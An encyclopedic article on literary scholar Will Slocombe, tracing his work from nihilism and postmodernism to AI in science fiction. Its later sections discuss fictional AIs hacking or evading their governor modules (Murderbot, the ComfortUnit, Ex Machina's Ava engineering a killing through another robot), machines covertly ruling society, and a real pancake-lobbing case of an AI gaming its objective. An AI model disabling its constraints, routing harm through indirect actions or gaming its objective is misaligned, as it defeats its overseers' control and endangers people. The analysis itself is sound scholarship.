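# Will Slocombe: literary scholar of science fiction and artificial intelligence

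## Studies and early work on nihilism at Aberystwyth

Will Slocombe is a literary scholar who works on science fiction, especially stories about artificial intelligence (AI). He is a Reader (a British academic rank just below professor) in English at the University of Liverpool. The university's *Dr Will Slocombe* page also lists him as director of the MA pathway in Science Fiction Studies and co-director of the Olaf Stapledon Centre for Speculative Futures, named after the British philosopher and novelist.

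Slocombe is a literary scholar, not a computer scientist, and his views on AI are mostly about what people believe AI to be. Most people met thinking machines in novels and films long before they could use one. Slocombe studies how fiction has pictured these machines and, as Jones (2021) puts it in *Researcher in Focus*, what that means for the way people use and misuse the concept elsewhere. He started out on a different subject, and his first book is about nihilism.

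Slocombe holds a BA, an MA and a PhD from the University of Wales, which then included Aberystwyth, and a postgraduate certificate in teaching in higher education. In his doctoral thesis, *Postmodern Nihilism*, Slocombe (2003) looks back on seven years at Aberystwyth, about as long as all three degrees would take, and thanks the university for a research studentship. He presented the thesis in September 2003. Aberystwyth's record of *Postmodern Nihilism* (2003) lists Tim Woods and Peter Barry as supervisors and 2 December as the award date. He also lectured at Aberystwyth, and Jones mentions a period as an independent writer and researcher before he joined Liverpool in 2014.

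### Nihilism, the sublime and postmodernism

Nihilism is a family of views holding that there is no ultimate truth, value or meaning. Slocombe starts from a list of five kinds by the scholar Karen Carr. Four of these deny, respectively, that anyone can have knowledge, that anything is true, that a world exists independently of the observer, and that any moral judgement is valid. The fifth is the feeling that life is pointless. Slocombe doubts that it belongs on the list, since existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre give nothingness a central place in consciousness without concluding that anyone must despair. He also rejects the popular inference that if nothing is true, everything is justified. He argues that if nothing is true, nothing is justified either, and that anyone who takes nihilism as a licence for selfishness or violence has added a principle of their own.

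The sublime is an older term from the theory of art for whatever is so great that it overwhelms the mind. It goes back to a Greek treatise, traditionally credited to Longinus, on how a speaker can enrapture an audience. In 1757, Edmund Burke linked it to terror. Slocombe illustrates this with a person at the foot of a mountain who imagines an avalanche. The fear has to overcome reason, but the person must not actually come to harm. For Immanuel Kant, the sublime concerned what has no form, and ideas that reason can conceive but the senses cannot picture.

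Postmodernism is a movement in late twentieth-century literature and theory that distrusts single, all-explaining accounts of the world. The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard called such accounts metanarratives and defined the postmodern as incredulity towards them. He also defined postmodern art as art that makes its audience feel that there is something the art cannot present. This second definition is very close to Kant's idea of the sublime, and Slocombe concludes that sublimity is part of what makes anything postmodern. This is why "sublime" comes before "postmodern" in the title of his book.

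### The argument of *Nihilism and the Sublime Postmodern*

Slocombe revised the thesis into *Nihilism and the Sublime Postmodern* (2005), which its publisher, Routledge, dates to 2006. He made most of his changes in the half on literature, replacing four chapters on apocalypse, the absurd, absence and space with chapters on aesthetics and ethics. The opening history is titled "Ex nihilo" in both the thesis and the book. The theory is easiest to follow in the thesis.

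He begins by distinguishing nihilism from nothing. Nothing is an abstract concept, while nihilism is a particular culture's interpretation of it, usually expressed as an accusation. People who hold the reigning ideology call their opponents nihilists because anyone who wants to remove that ideology seems to them to offer nothing. The word's meaning therefore changes with the reigning ideology, and its history is largely a history of these accusations.

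That history starts mainly in the Romantic period. In 1799 the philosopher Friedrich Jacobi wrote to Johann Fichte that Fichte's kind of idealism, which traced everything back to the activity of the self, was nihilism. Scholars have found the word as early as 1733, but that use seems to have had no influence. For the half century after Jacobi's letter, a nihilist was, roughly, an atheist who trusted reason. In the 1850s and 1860s the word took on a political meaning in Russia. Ivan Turgenev applied it to Bazarov, a character in his novel *Fathers and Sons* (1862). The critic Dmitrii Pisarev then adopted it for himself, while the rival radicals around Nikolai Chernyshevsky rejected it. Slocombe thinks the Russian Nihilists were barely nihilists, since they wanted to bring down a social order and had little interest in nothingness.

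Friedrich Nietzsche turned the charge of nihilism against Christianity itself. He argued that Christianity had taught Europeans to prize truthfulness, and that when they applied this standard to Christian belief, they could no longer sustain it and were left with a void. Slocombe's last stage before postmodernism is National Socialism, with the Holocaust as a state's attempt to annihilate whatever it counted as other. He sorts the four stages by whether the nihilism is passive or active and whether it belongs to individuals or to a society. He classes Jacobi's rationalists as passive individuals, the Russians as active individuals, Nietzsche's Christian Europe as a passive society, and Nazi Germany as an active society.

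The book's originality lies in connecting the history of nihilism with the parallel history of the sublime. Slocombe wrote that earlier studies had linked postmodernism to nihilism or to the sublime, but that none had explicitly linked nihilism and the sublime within postmodernism. He claims that what one age finds sublime, another calls nihilistic.

| Dominant outlook | Sublime | Nihilistic |
|---|---|---|
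| Christianity | Elevation towards God | Reason and humanity |
| Enlightenment modernity | Reason and humanity | The divine; authoritarianism |
| Postmodernism | The irrational | Transcendence; metanarratives |

The pattern is suggestive, but it simplifies the history. Slocombe's source for the Enlightenment's view of religion as nihilistic is Nietzsche, who wrote a century after Kant and hardly represents the Enlightenment. Slocombe writes a chronological history of nihilism but warns that any such history does violence to the past by forcing a reading on it. The last row is better supported. *Nihilism and the Sublime in Lyotard*, a journal article in the University of Dundee's research collection, argues that Lyotard's later work offers the sublime as a response to nihilism and also identifies the two. This supports the pairing from outside Slocombe's work, but only for Lyotard.

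Critics often call postmodernism nihilistic. Slocombe disagrees, using the analogy of a fence that is white on one side and black on the other. A person on the white side says the fence is white, a person on the black side says it is black, and each is right from where they stand, which is relativism. A pluralist sits on top of the fence and agrees with both. A nihilist tells all three that they are wrong. Relativists and pluralists deny that there is an absolute truth, whereas nihilists deny that there is any truth at all. Slocombe places postmodernists with the relativists and pluralists.

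Postmodernism makes nihilism apply to itself. Anyone who earnestly asserts that "there is no truth" silently makes an exception for that claim. Slocombe calls this modernist nihilism and includes all earlier kinds of nihilism in it. It is as much a metanarrative as anything it attacks, and it is authoritarian because the person who holds it rejects everyone else's truths but keeps their own. A postmodern nihilist gives up the exception, so the claim also applies to itself, and if it is true, it is not true.

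Slocombe recognises that "There is no truth" produces no paradox if it is simply false, as opponents of nihilism have generally said it is. In a footnote, he therefore replaces it with a version of the liar paradox, "This sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction whether one takes it as true or false. From then on he treats nihilism as equivalent to that sentence. This is a large substitution to make in a footnote, because the liar sentence concerns only itself, while the nihilist's claim was about everything. An opponent can accept that the liar sentence is a paradox and still think the nihilist's claim is false.

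Slocombe prefers the self-cancelling version of nihilism for ethical reasons. After the Holocaust, the philosopher Theodor Adorno demanded that thinking also be thinking against itself, and a nihilism that cannot exempt itself meets that demand. Nobody can use it to dictate to others, though it is harder to say whether anyone can use it to recommend anything. Slocombe reports a similar objection to Lyotard, that his instruction to distrust metanarratives looks like another metanarrative, and it is not obvious that postmodern nihilism avoids this problem. Slocombe did apply the idea consistently to his own thesis, and his abstract ends by concluding that the thesis cannot be a thesis. The thesis opens with "The Preface" and closes with "The Preface Again", both names that logicians give to paradoxes about authors who admit to errors in their own books.

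### The empty house in *House of Leaves*

Slocombe applies the theory most clearly in his reading of Mark Z. Danielewski's novel *House of Leaves* (2000). The reading takes up several pages in the last chapter of the thesis, and in 2005 he published a full article on the novel in the journal *Modern Fiction Studies*, "'This is not for you': Nihilism and the House that Jacques Built". The Jacques of the title is Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher of deconstruction, a way of reading that looks for points where a text's structure undermines itself.

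In the novel, the Navidson family come home from a weekend away to find a new door in their house. Behind it is a blank, almost black space about the size of a cupboard. Motion-sensitive cameras recorded no change while they were out. The space then grows too large for the house to hold. Will Navidson films his explorations of it, an old man called Zampanò writes a study of the film, and a younger man, Johnny Truant, adds his own story in notes to the study. Editors add a fourth level. *The Acceptance of Not Knowing* (Alexander, 2025), a student essay on the novel, quotes the part of the article where Slocombe matches the four levels to a basement, two floors and a loft, so that the book is a house made of leaves of paper as well as a book about a house.

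Slocombe argues that people build houses to keep emptiness out, so every house stands on top of the emptiness it was meant to exclude. Nietzsche described nihilism as the uncanniest of guests, standing at the door, and Danielewski puts that door inside the house. Slocombe then draws on Derrida's idea that the centre of a structure organises all the parts and so cannot be one of them, which places it both inside and outside the structure. The dark space has this role in the Navidson house because it defines the whole building but is missing from its plan. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Slocombe writes that the house "seeks to unwrite its own creation". His thesis describes the same kind of nihilism, one that includes itself in what it cancels.

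Readers are in no better position than Navidson, who goes back into the house after several disasters to film the emptiness and so turn it into something he can look at. A critic who explains what the house means is doing much the same, and Slocombe noticed that this applied to him. The novel's mock-scholarly theories include one called the Haven-Slocum theory, and Slocombe proposes in a footnote that his own should perhaps be the Slocombe "Haven" Theory, since it makes the house a haven for nothingness.

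Slocombe's reading explains the emptiness of the house better than it explains the book's ending. Alexander also cites the critic Natalie Hamilton's observation that the minds of the people inside the house can alter it, and describes how Navidson finally gets out when he recognises his love for his partner, Karen Green. If the house responds to its visitors in this way, they may bring the void with them, and an ordinary human attachment is enough to end it, which makes the book more hopeful than Slocombe's account of it.

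### Games and machine gods

Slocombe was already writing about machines. His chapter "A 'Majestic' Reflexivity: Machine-Gods and the Creation of the Playing Subject", published in the same year as the *House of Leaves* article, discusses *Deus Ex* and its sequel *Deus Ex: Invisible War*, two computer games about conspiracies in a near future. In the first, the player can finish the story by merging with an artificial intelligence that intends to govern the world. The chapter uses the term "reflexive", which his thesis had applied to a nihilism that turns on itself, to describe games and how they shape the player.

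In 2008, Slocombe and C. Price wrote an article on designing a learning game for several disciplines around *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's 1984 novel about an artificial intelligence that hires a hacker to help free it from the limits its makers set. They used the novel as teaching material and were not studying AI in fiction. Slocombe returned to machine gods in 2010 with "Of Machine Gods and Technological Daemons", a chapter on "divine patterns" in contemporary fiction about technology.

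Much of his other work from these years was on games and digital media. He joined the editorial advisory board of the journal *Writing Technologies* in 2007, and in 2008 he guest-edited an issue of *Genre*, where he also published an article on narrative and new media. A 2008 chapter takes its title, "Beyond Good and Evil", from Nietzsche and discusses the "inhuman ethics" of two games in which the player is a vampire. Judging by titles alone, this is the only work that connects games to Nietzsche, the philosopher of the nihilism book. Jones lists the nihilism and games research together as Slocombe's early work, without saying that either led to the other.

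His last publication in this area before he moved to Liverpool was a 2013 chapter on games in the fiction of Iain M. Banks, the Scottish novelist whose Culture books are set in a civilisation governed mostly by artificial minds.

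## The move to Liverpool and to artificial intelligence in fiction

Slocombe was a Lecturer in American Literature at Liverpool in 2016 and still had that title in March 2017. By 2021 he was a Senior Lecturer, and he is now a Reader in English. His main subject at Liverpool has been science fiction.

### The collection and the course

The University of Liverpool's library houses the collection of the Science Fiction Foundation, a charity that moved there from a London polytechnic in 1993. It also holds the papers of Olaf Stapledon and an archive of John Wyndham, another British science fiction novelist. Jones calls the university's science fiction holdings the largest catalogued collection in Europe. Liverpool had taught science fiction before Slocombe came. Its handbook for 2001–2002 describes an MA on the genre's origins and limits, its politics, its treatment of gender and its speculations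 about time.

According to Jones, the new job gave Slocombe the chance to revive this teaching and make more use of the collection, and his research changed as a result. He kept his interest in cultural concepts but began to treat science fiction as a store of imagined technologies, social techniques and ideological visions of the future. Jones was writing for the university, which had reason to credit its own library, and Slocombe had been writing about machine gods and *Neuromancer* long before he moved. But the dates of his publications and talks are consistent with Jones's account. According to the University of Liverpool, in 2016 he published an interview with the novelist Alastair Reynolds, a literary biography of the fantasy writer Margaret Weis, "Artificial Reading (Mk II)" and an essay on AI for general readers. He spoke at a Cambridge workshop on AI narratives in 2017 and gave a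 keynote lecture on fantasies of control in 2018.

Besides directing the MA pathway, Slocombe has taught one of its modules, "Science Fiction and the Contemporary", which covers how writers such as Margaret Atwood and Joanna Russ respond to their own time and place. The University of Liverpool's *Literature and Science* page lists it alongside a module on using the archive, taught by Andy Sawyer.

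The Olaf Stapledon Centre brings together English, philosophy and the library's special collections. Slocombe runs it with the philosopher Michael Hauskeller and Joanne Fitton, a deputy director of the university's libraries and museums, and usually handles its consultancy work. The University of Liverpool's *Contact Us* page for the centre lists five current doctoral students, three of whom work on AI or robots in fiction.

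In November 2016 he and Sawyer held a workshop on the timelines that Stapledon drew up for *Last and First Men* (1930), a novel covering several billion years of human history. They asked people to compare Stapledon's predictions with later events and to consider what the predictions revealed about his own time, according to the University of Liverpool's *Writing a History of the Future*. Participants then drew their own timelines, some for a time capsule due to be opened in 2030. Slocombe similarly reads stories about AI as evidence about the people who tell them.

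Slocombe was probably reviews editor of *Foundation*, the Science Fiction Foundation's journal, for about two years at most, but sources disagree on the dates. The University of Liverpool's *Dr Will Slocombe BA, MA, PhD (Wales), PGCtHE* page lists him as reviews editor from 2017 to the present, while the newer *Will Slocombe* profile dates an editorship from 2019. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Foundation* entry lists Sawyer as reviews editor up to issue 129, which at three issues a year would be early 2018. In the first issue of 2020, the Science Fiction Foundation (2020) listed Allen Stroud as book reviews editor and Slocombe as a member of the editorial team.

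### The 2016 essay on "our trouble with AI"

Slocombe published *What science fiction tells us about our trouble with AI* in July 2016 in *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. The British and American governments were then studying the economic and social effects of AI. He thought they were neglecting public attitudes, which he considered arguably one of the biggest issues.

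He begins by arguing that people take "AI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) because science fiction has shaped their understanding of it. AGI is AI with the general intelligence and aptitudes of a human, but "AI" also covers much narrower systems, such as expert systems or the computer-controlled opponents in a game, whose limits players soon learn to exploit. He thinks we can learn far more from science fiction about attitudes to the technology than about the technology itself, so politicians could use it to find out what the public believes and, where necessary, correct it.

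His main example is Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), in which a detective distrusts robots because one saved him instead of a child. Two cars had gone into a river, and the robot chose him because he had the better chance of surviving. The scene encourages viewers to see the robot as inhuman, a pattern of encoded behaviour with no morality. Slocombe asks whether the robot was wrong, since saving one life is better than losing two and nobody calls doctors inhuman when they reason this way in an emergency. He suggests that people may really be worried that the robot was right. A machine that reasons differently might show them that their moral codes are contingent, when they want to believe those codes apply everywhere.

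The comparison with triage is a good answer to the objection that calculating is inhuman in itself, but a weaker one to the detective, who could accept triage and still believe that a child should come first even at worse odds. Slocombe partly concedes this, calling the greater good in this case debatable and saying that the robot's percentages could reflect only what its programmers had allowed for. He also mentions that the detective later saves humanity from VIKI, a rogue AI, but the robot at the river could not have known that he would.

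Slocombe then sorts the stories by what their machines do. In the *Matrix* and *Terminator* films and Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse*, AIs take over the world. In other stories, such as the television series *Person of Interest* and Neal Asher's Polity books, they control society less openly or help one faction control it. He finds relatively few stories about cooperation, and names only Isaac Asimov's and Ann Leckie's. He finds this pattern hypocritical, because people seem to accept surveillance by governments and companies but not by an AI.

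One response would be to teach machines human ethics, but then someone has to choose the teachers and the standards. Earlier in 2016, members of the public had tried to trick Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into making offensive statements. Slocombe concludes that we do not trust robots to think for themselves, do not trust ourselves to program them or use them ethically, and cannot trust ourselves to teach them. He ends by saying that perhaps "the problem is us".

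Tay is weak evidence for the last of these. It showed that hostile strangers could corrupt a system that learned from anyone who wrote to it, but a system with chosen teachers might have done better. Slocombe's question about whose standards the teachers should follow does not depend on Tay and is much harder to answer.

### Does fiction show what the public thinks?

In the essay, Slocombe infers public attitudes from a selection of novels, films and television series, without surveys or interviews, and the inference is weak in several places. Stories need conflict, and a machine that works as intended gives a writer little of it, so murderous computers in fiction may reflect the needs of plotting more than public fear. People can also enjoy *The Terminator* without believing that anything like it will happen.

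His selection is also open to question. He leaves out Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably alongside much cleverer machines, although he had published on Banks three years earlier. TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI*, by contrast, describes how decades of robots portrayed as friends, colleagues and even lovers have encouraged people to treat chatbots as if they were human. If fiction has encouraged people both to fear machines and to grow fond of them, counting hostile robots will not show which attitude they took from it.

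Slocombe's point about the confusion between AI and AGI is better supported. The novelist L. R. Lam told TechRadar that fictional machines with minds lead people to think that language models "are more than they are". *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) supports his view that fiction is a poor guide to the technology. Most of the AI used in fields such as finance, medicine and policing is machine learning, which recent science fiction has been slow to reflect. But fiction is only one influence on the public, and *Life, but not as we know it*, an article on AI and the popular imagination, treats it as one of several interwoven strands of public discourse. Stories are good evidence of which ideas about AI are in circulation, but it would take a survey to find out how many people hold them and how strongly.

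Slocombe also assumed that AI as popular culture imagined it did not yet exist, which was true in July 2016. In late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the leading models can discuss almost any subject and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone who hears "AI" and imagines a general-purpose machine is much less mistaken now than in 2016.

### Robots as citizens

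In a March 2017 essay, reprinted on the University of Liverpool's *Data and the Digital* page, Slocombe turned from the subject of trusting machines to that of admitting them to society. A draft report on European legislation had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" with rights and obligations, but it also advised designers to include kill switches. Slocombe called this a somewhat self-contradictory gift of citizenship.

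Slocombe argues that citizenship has always depended on who counts as "us". In Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*, people earn the vote through federal service, and a shared alien enemy unites humanity. In Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*, he finds a parallel between a colony seeking independence from an empire and an AI seeking its own legal identity. The European proposal is a less convincing example. Much of the draft dealt with legal liability, as Slocombe acknowledges, and a legal person need not be a citizen. A company, for example, is a legal person, and a court can dissolve it without contradiction.

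### Technology trees in *Civilization*

Slocombe's most detailed work from this period is about *Civilization*, a series of computer games in which the player guides a people from 4000 BCE to roughly the present. Progress follows a "technology tree", a chart showing which discoveries are needed for others. In *Civilization IV*, for example, a player needs Sailing and Iron Working before Compass. In *Technology Trees*, Ghys had already described such trees as deterministic and pointed out that they have to both represent history and make the game work.

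In *Playing Games with Technology* (2019), published in the history of science journal *Osiris*, Slocombe sets out six assumptions behind the trees:

1. Any sufficiently advanced civilisation knows all the fundamental technologies, such as fire.
2. A civilisation is a single society with a single goal, and it knows what it will discover before it starts looking.
3. Progress goes one way. Nobody forgets a discovery, even if the civilisation shrinks to one small city.
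4. Every technology is useful, and research never reaches a dead end.
5. Nothing exists outside the tree. A player who has Computers cannot use them to create artificial intelligence.
6. The tree itself never changes during play.

The games also treat Communism, Philosophy and Religion as things to research. Slocombe objects that this makes human society look like a system that anyone could write in code and keep refining. Some sequences are also odd. In *Civilization V*, Telecommunications requires Ecology, which requires Penicillin, which requires Refrigeration.

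He then follows single technologies through the six main games released between 1991 and 2016. His fullest example is Computers.

| Game | Needed before Computers | What Computers lead to |
|---|---|---|
| *Civilization* (1991) | Mathematics, Electronics | Robotics, Space Flight |
| *Civilization II* (1996) | Mass Production, Miniaturization | Robotics, Space Flight |
| *Civilization III* (2001) | Reaching Modern Times | Laser, Miniaturization |
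| *Civilization IV* (2005) | Radio (and Plastics, in an expansion) | Genetics, Fiber Optics, Robotics |
| *Civilization V* (2010) | Electronics, Mass Media | Robotics |
| *Civilization VI* (2016) | Electricity, Radio | Telecommunications, Robotics |

Miniaturization comes before Computers in the second game and after it in the third. More broadly, Slocombe sees a shift from computers for calculation and space exploration to computers for media and communication. The designers kept revising the tree as the uses of computers changed, but players of each version encountered its path as the only possible one. He argues that the revisions show technology could have developed differently, even though a fixed tree implies that it could not.

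Other technologies also change across the series. In *Civilization II*, players with laser technology can shield their cities from nuclear missiles, an echo of the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" programme. By *Civilization V*, they can only build bomb shelters. The internet is a "world project" in the fourth game, much like a wonder of the modern world. It becomes an ordinary technology in the fifth and appears only indirectly in the sixth, through "Social Media".

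The comparison is ingenious, though the evidence for Computers is mixed. In *Civilization V* they give the player nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which have little to do with media. Some changes may also have served only to balance the game. Slocombe allows for this and calls the series only a limited barometer of public awareness.

He is less cautious in his claims about the players. The series had sold more than 33 million copies, which he takes as a sign of how many people have to some degree absorbed its model of history. In a footnote he cites the games scholar D. Carr, who had objected that finding a fantasy in a game does not show that it affects anyone's attitudes. Slocombe replies that teachers use these games in history lessons, so somebody should question their assumptions. That is a good reason to have students analyse the trees, as he recommends, but it does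 not answer Carr's objection. His essay on AI also moves from what a work contains to what its audience believes without showing that one leads to the other.

### *Westworld* and "British" AI

Slocombe also published a chapter in 2019 on the television series *Westworld*, which is set in a theme park where lifelike robots repeat scripted storylines for paying guests, and some of them begin to break out. He reads the series itself as a set of loops, because it reworks questions from earlier AI stories about consciousness, agency, human uniqueness, and freedom versus control. He asks whether these questions work as an ideological mask, since viewers wondering whether a robot can escape its script may not ask whether they could escape the systems they live in themselves.

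He draws on the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who argued that Disneyland is presented as make-believe so that the America outside will seem real. *Westworld* could work similarly, with obviously programmed robots making the audience feel free by comparison. This idea complicates the 2016 essay, because if stories about AI can mask other concerns, a critic cannot simply infer attitudes to AI from them. The robots may stand for employers, corporations or the television industry.

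In the last of the three 2019 pieces, *Post-national futures in national contexts*, Slocombe considers whose attitudes these are. His subject is the "British Boom" in science fiction of the late 1990s. Critics defined the Boom by contrast with American and European work, and he argues that they therefore overlooked regional differences within the United Kingdom, which was devolving power to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. He looks for such differences in the treatment of AI in works by Asher, from England, Banks, from Scotland, and Reynolds, from Wales. This is a hard test because the works are set in the far future, by which time the genre tends to assume that nations will have disappeared. The question of whose attitudes are being described also applies to his 2016 essay, in which he wrote of what "we" fear and whom "we" trust but took all his examples from fiction in English, most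 of it American.

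## Control by machines and control of machines in fiction

In 2018 Slocombe gave a keynote lecture at GIFCON, a fantasy conference at the University of Glasgow whose theme that year was escapism. The University of Liverpool gives the lecture's subtitle as "Fantasies of Control in Fictions of Artificial Intelligence". A fantasy of control could be a hope of controlling machines or a fear of being controlled by them. Slocombe later published a chapter on each, one in 2020 on machines that run whole societies and one in 2021 on a device for restraining a machine.

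### Societies run by machines

The earlier chapter, *Machine Visions* (2020), appeared in *AI Narratives*, an Oxford University Press collection on intelligent machines in Western literature and film. According to Henrickson's (2020) review, the book came out of workshops that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge ran with the Royal Society. Slocombe spoke at one of them in 2017; his talk was titled "Emergent Patterns (#1): Welcome to the Machine". In the contents list on the centre's *AI Narratives* page, his chapter on control by machines comes directly after Kanta Dihal's on machines as slaves.

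In *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, an essay on the whole collection, Davidson briefly summarises Slocombe's argument and connects it with techno-solutionism, the conviction that technology can solve every problem. According to Davidson, Slocombe finds that in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", the work of Isaac Asimov and the television series *Person of Interest*, the more an artificial mastermind takes control, the more it requires a society that runs on code and mechanical routine, in which people become interchangeable parts of one large machine.

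In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in identical underground rooms, and the Machine supplies their food, music and conversation. The authorities kill any infant who looks likely to grow up too strong for life in the rooms. By the end nobody understands the whole system, and when it breaks down the inhabitants die. Asimov's clearest case of machine rule is "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four Machines plan the world's economy. They arrange small economic losses that move their human opponents into harmless jobs. In *Person of Interest*, a surveillance system identifies people who are about to be involved in a violent crime and gives its human helpers only a social security number.

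Slocombe had made a related complaint about the *Civilization* games, which make human society look like something anyone could code. Here he turns it into a claim about power, which is most convincing when it describes the information a machine would need to rule. A computer can manage only what reaches it as data, so people must first be sorted into categories. But tax offices also sort people into categories, and governments were numbering their citizens long before they had AI. Banks's Culture novels are harder to reconcile with the claim, because the humans in them still live much as they please. Current language models also work from ordinary speech and prose, so a machine ruler today might have less need than Forster's to make people live by its routines.

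Davidson thinks the process is already under way in the United States. He describes technology investors helping to lay off government workers and putting their own algorithms into federal computer systems. In his example, though, people, not machines, are in charge, and they use software to do what they want, which may be just as bad for the workers.

Henrickson admired the collection's historical range but found it less imaginative than a book about imaginative thinking should be. She objected that no chapter deals adequately with the intellectual autonomy of machines. In her view, the contributors always measure machines against humans and mostly restate the accepted idea that intelligent machines may be superhuman, slaves or both, but depend on human control for their existence and value. Her review gives Slocombe's chapter only a clause, and the objection partly fits it. A machine that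 has turned its makers into components no longer depends on their control, but Davidson's summary covers only what happens to the people, not what such a machine might think or want.

Gabriel Recchia, who wrote the last chapter of the same book, used computational methods to study AI in English-language film and television. He found that the word "control" was common, often in connection with humans or AIs losing it. On screen, this usually means that circuits malfunction or robots rebel. Real systems are more likely to fail by doing exactly what their instructions reward. In the example that Henrickson repeats, an AI lobs a pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible. Recchia accepted that stories about evil overlords may reflect a legitimate concern about how companies and states use AI, but he thought it a shame that films miss the real failures, which would also make good plots.

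His point applies to most of the killer computers Slocombe has written about, though less to Forster's Machine, which never rebels and wears out after people have forgotten how to repair it. It applies least to the fiction Slocombe turned to next, in which a machine follows the exact wording of its restrictions but evades their purpose.

### Governor modules in the *Murderbot Diaries*

Slocombe edited *Minding the Future* (2021) with two philosophers, Barry Dainton of Liverpool and Attila Tanyi of the Arctic University of Norway. Its contributors use science fiction to discuss questions such as whether a machine could be a person and whether a human could love one. In their preface, the editors concede that science fiction writers may have failed to predict digital technology, but say they were among the first to grasp how momentous artificial minds could be. The book also has a glossary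 and a timeline for general readers, and a short coda by Slocombe, "Readme: A User's Guide to Humanity".

His main contribution is a chapter he wrote with Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who works on machine ethics and ways to verify what autonomous systems will do. She also joined him as a guest for "More than just 'Science Fiction'", a public lecture on AI in literature, film and games that the University of Liverpool announced in May 2021.

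Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, discuss governor modules, components that check or limit an AI system's actions, usually against a set of ethical rules. Their source is Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, a series of novellas and other stories that began in 2017. The narrator is a Security Unit, which a company rents out as a guard. Security Units are "constructs", machines with some human tissue, often neural. Wells's "bots" are wholly inorganic and never violate their programming, so only constructs need governor modules. The narrator, which calls itself Murderbot, has hacked its own module. It is now free to massacre its clients, but it has spent most of the 35,000 hours since on films, serials, books and music.

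In his 2016 essay, Slocombe used stories as evidence of what the public believes. Slocombe and Dennis instead treat Wells's series as a set of test cases, which can be useful whatever readers believe. Wells describes the technology vaguely, and they work out what a designer would have to decide to fill in the details. They do not try to judge whether she got the technology right.

One decision is whether the module permits or prohibits actions. A permitting module holds a model of everything the machine may do and blocks everything else, while a prohibiting module lists what the machine may not do and allows the rest. The difference matters most in unforeseen situations, where a permitting module would block a harmless new action and a prohibiting module would allow a harmful one. Slocombe and Dennis compare the prohibiting kind to Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which, in order of priority,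 forbid a robot to injure a human, require it to obey orders, and require it to protect itself. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the First Law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, which it can obey only by acting.

The designer must also decide where to put the module. It can sit in front of the machine's decision-making and pass along only permissible actions for further thought. This takes a lot of processing, because the module has to assess every potential action first. Alternatively, it can sit beside the decision-making, like Jiminy Cricket, and answer yes or no to whatever the machine proposes. This takes less processing, but it leaves the ethics in a separate part that someone might remove. Slocombe and Dennis describe the first machine as one that can think only ethically, and the second as one that wants to do something while its conscience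 objects.

They add that removing the module in front would stop the machine from thinking at all. This is true only if the module is part of the thinking. If it only filters options, removing it would leave the machine with more options to choose from, so a module in front would be no safer than one at the side.

Finally, the module can intervene at different stages of an action.

| Stage | What it means for an AI | Result if the module intervenes here |
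|---|---|---|
| Conceive | The action is a possible solution to a problem | Killing never comes up as an option |
| Desire | The action is the preferred solution | Killing comes up, but the AI does not prefer it |
| Perform | The AI carries out the action | The AI may prefer to kill but cannot do it |

None of these definitions requires the machine to feel anything. A chess program "desires" a move in this sense when it ranks that move first. An intervention at the desire stage can also be a matter of degree. The module might rank killing so low that the machine would choose it only if it had no other option.

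### The ComfortUnit's request

Slocombe and Dennis test these distinctions on a scene from *Artificial Condition* (2018), in which Murderbot talks to a ComfortUnit, a construct it calls a "sexbot", which belongs to a human named Tlacey. A spaceship's AI tells Murderbot that the unit is probably telling the truth, because its governor module is engaged. The module must therefore cover speech as well as physical acts.

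The ComfortUnit then proposes that they kill all the humans. To Murderbot this sounds like something a human would say, so the words may have come from Tlacey. But the feeling behind them seems real and aimed at one human. Murderbot asks whether Tlacey knows the unit wants to kill her, and the unit says she does. The unit then sends Murderbot a package of malware. Murderbot does not open it, but later examines the contents and finds the message "Please help me."

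So the ComfortUnit can conceive of killing Tlacey and want to do it, and the module presumably stops it only at the last stage. Tlacey, who owns the unit, relies on this and keeps it even though she knows it wants her dead. Slocombe and Dennis find it odd that the module still lets the unit ask for help from Murderbot, which has no working module and could kill her.

A designer would probably struggle to close that route. "Please help me" is not a request to kill anyone, and Murderbot could answer it in other ways. Murderbot eventually disables the unit's module and tells the unit not to hurt anyone on the transit ring, though it cannot enforce this. A module that blocked every remark that might eventually lead to harm would have to predict what each listener would do, and would probably leave the unit unable to say much.

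Slocombe and Dennis find the same gap between direct and indirect action in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014). An AI called Ava whispers something to another robot, Kyoko, and shortly afterwards their maker, Nathan, has a knife in his back. They point out that Nathan steps backwards onto the blade, although several critics have written that Kyoko stabs him. Ava may have told Kyoko only to stand in the corridor and hold up a knife, which is a harmless instruction on its own, and Kyoko may not have known its purpose. A rule against killing would not have stopped Kyoko, and it could have stopped Ava only if it covered her plan as well as her actions.

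Wells's module sometimes punishes a unit for a forbidden action instead of blocking the action. In *All Systems Red* (2017), Murderbot explains that a unit may be punished for speaking disrespectfully to a client, and that its module would "fry" it if it strayed more than a hundred metres from its clients. Slocombe and Dennis mention this in a footnote, but it complicates their reading of the ComfortUnit. A threat of punishment works on a unit's desires, since expecting pain gives it a reason to prefer something else. The ComfortUnit may therefore be physically able to kill Tlacey but afraid to.

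### A module that fails

Murderbot took its name from a massacre at a mining site called Ganaka Pit. The company then erased part of its memory, so at first it does not know whether it hacked its module after malfunctioning and killing its clients, or hacked it in order to kill them. It discovers that a rival mining installation had sent malware to delay a shipment. The malware spread from the ComfortUnits' data feeds to the security system, and then to everything on the site that could move. Murderbot killed people while its module was still in place, and hacked the replacement module so that this could not happen again.

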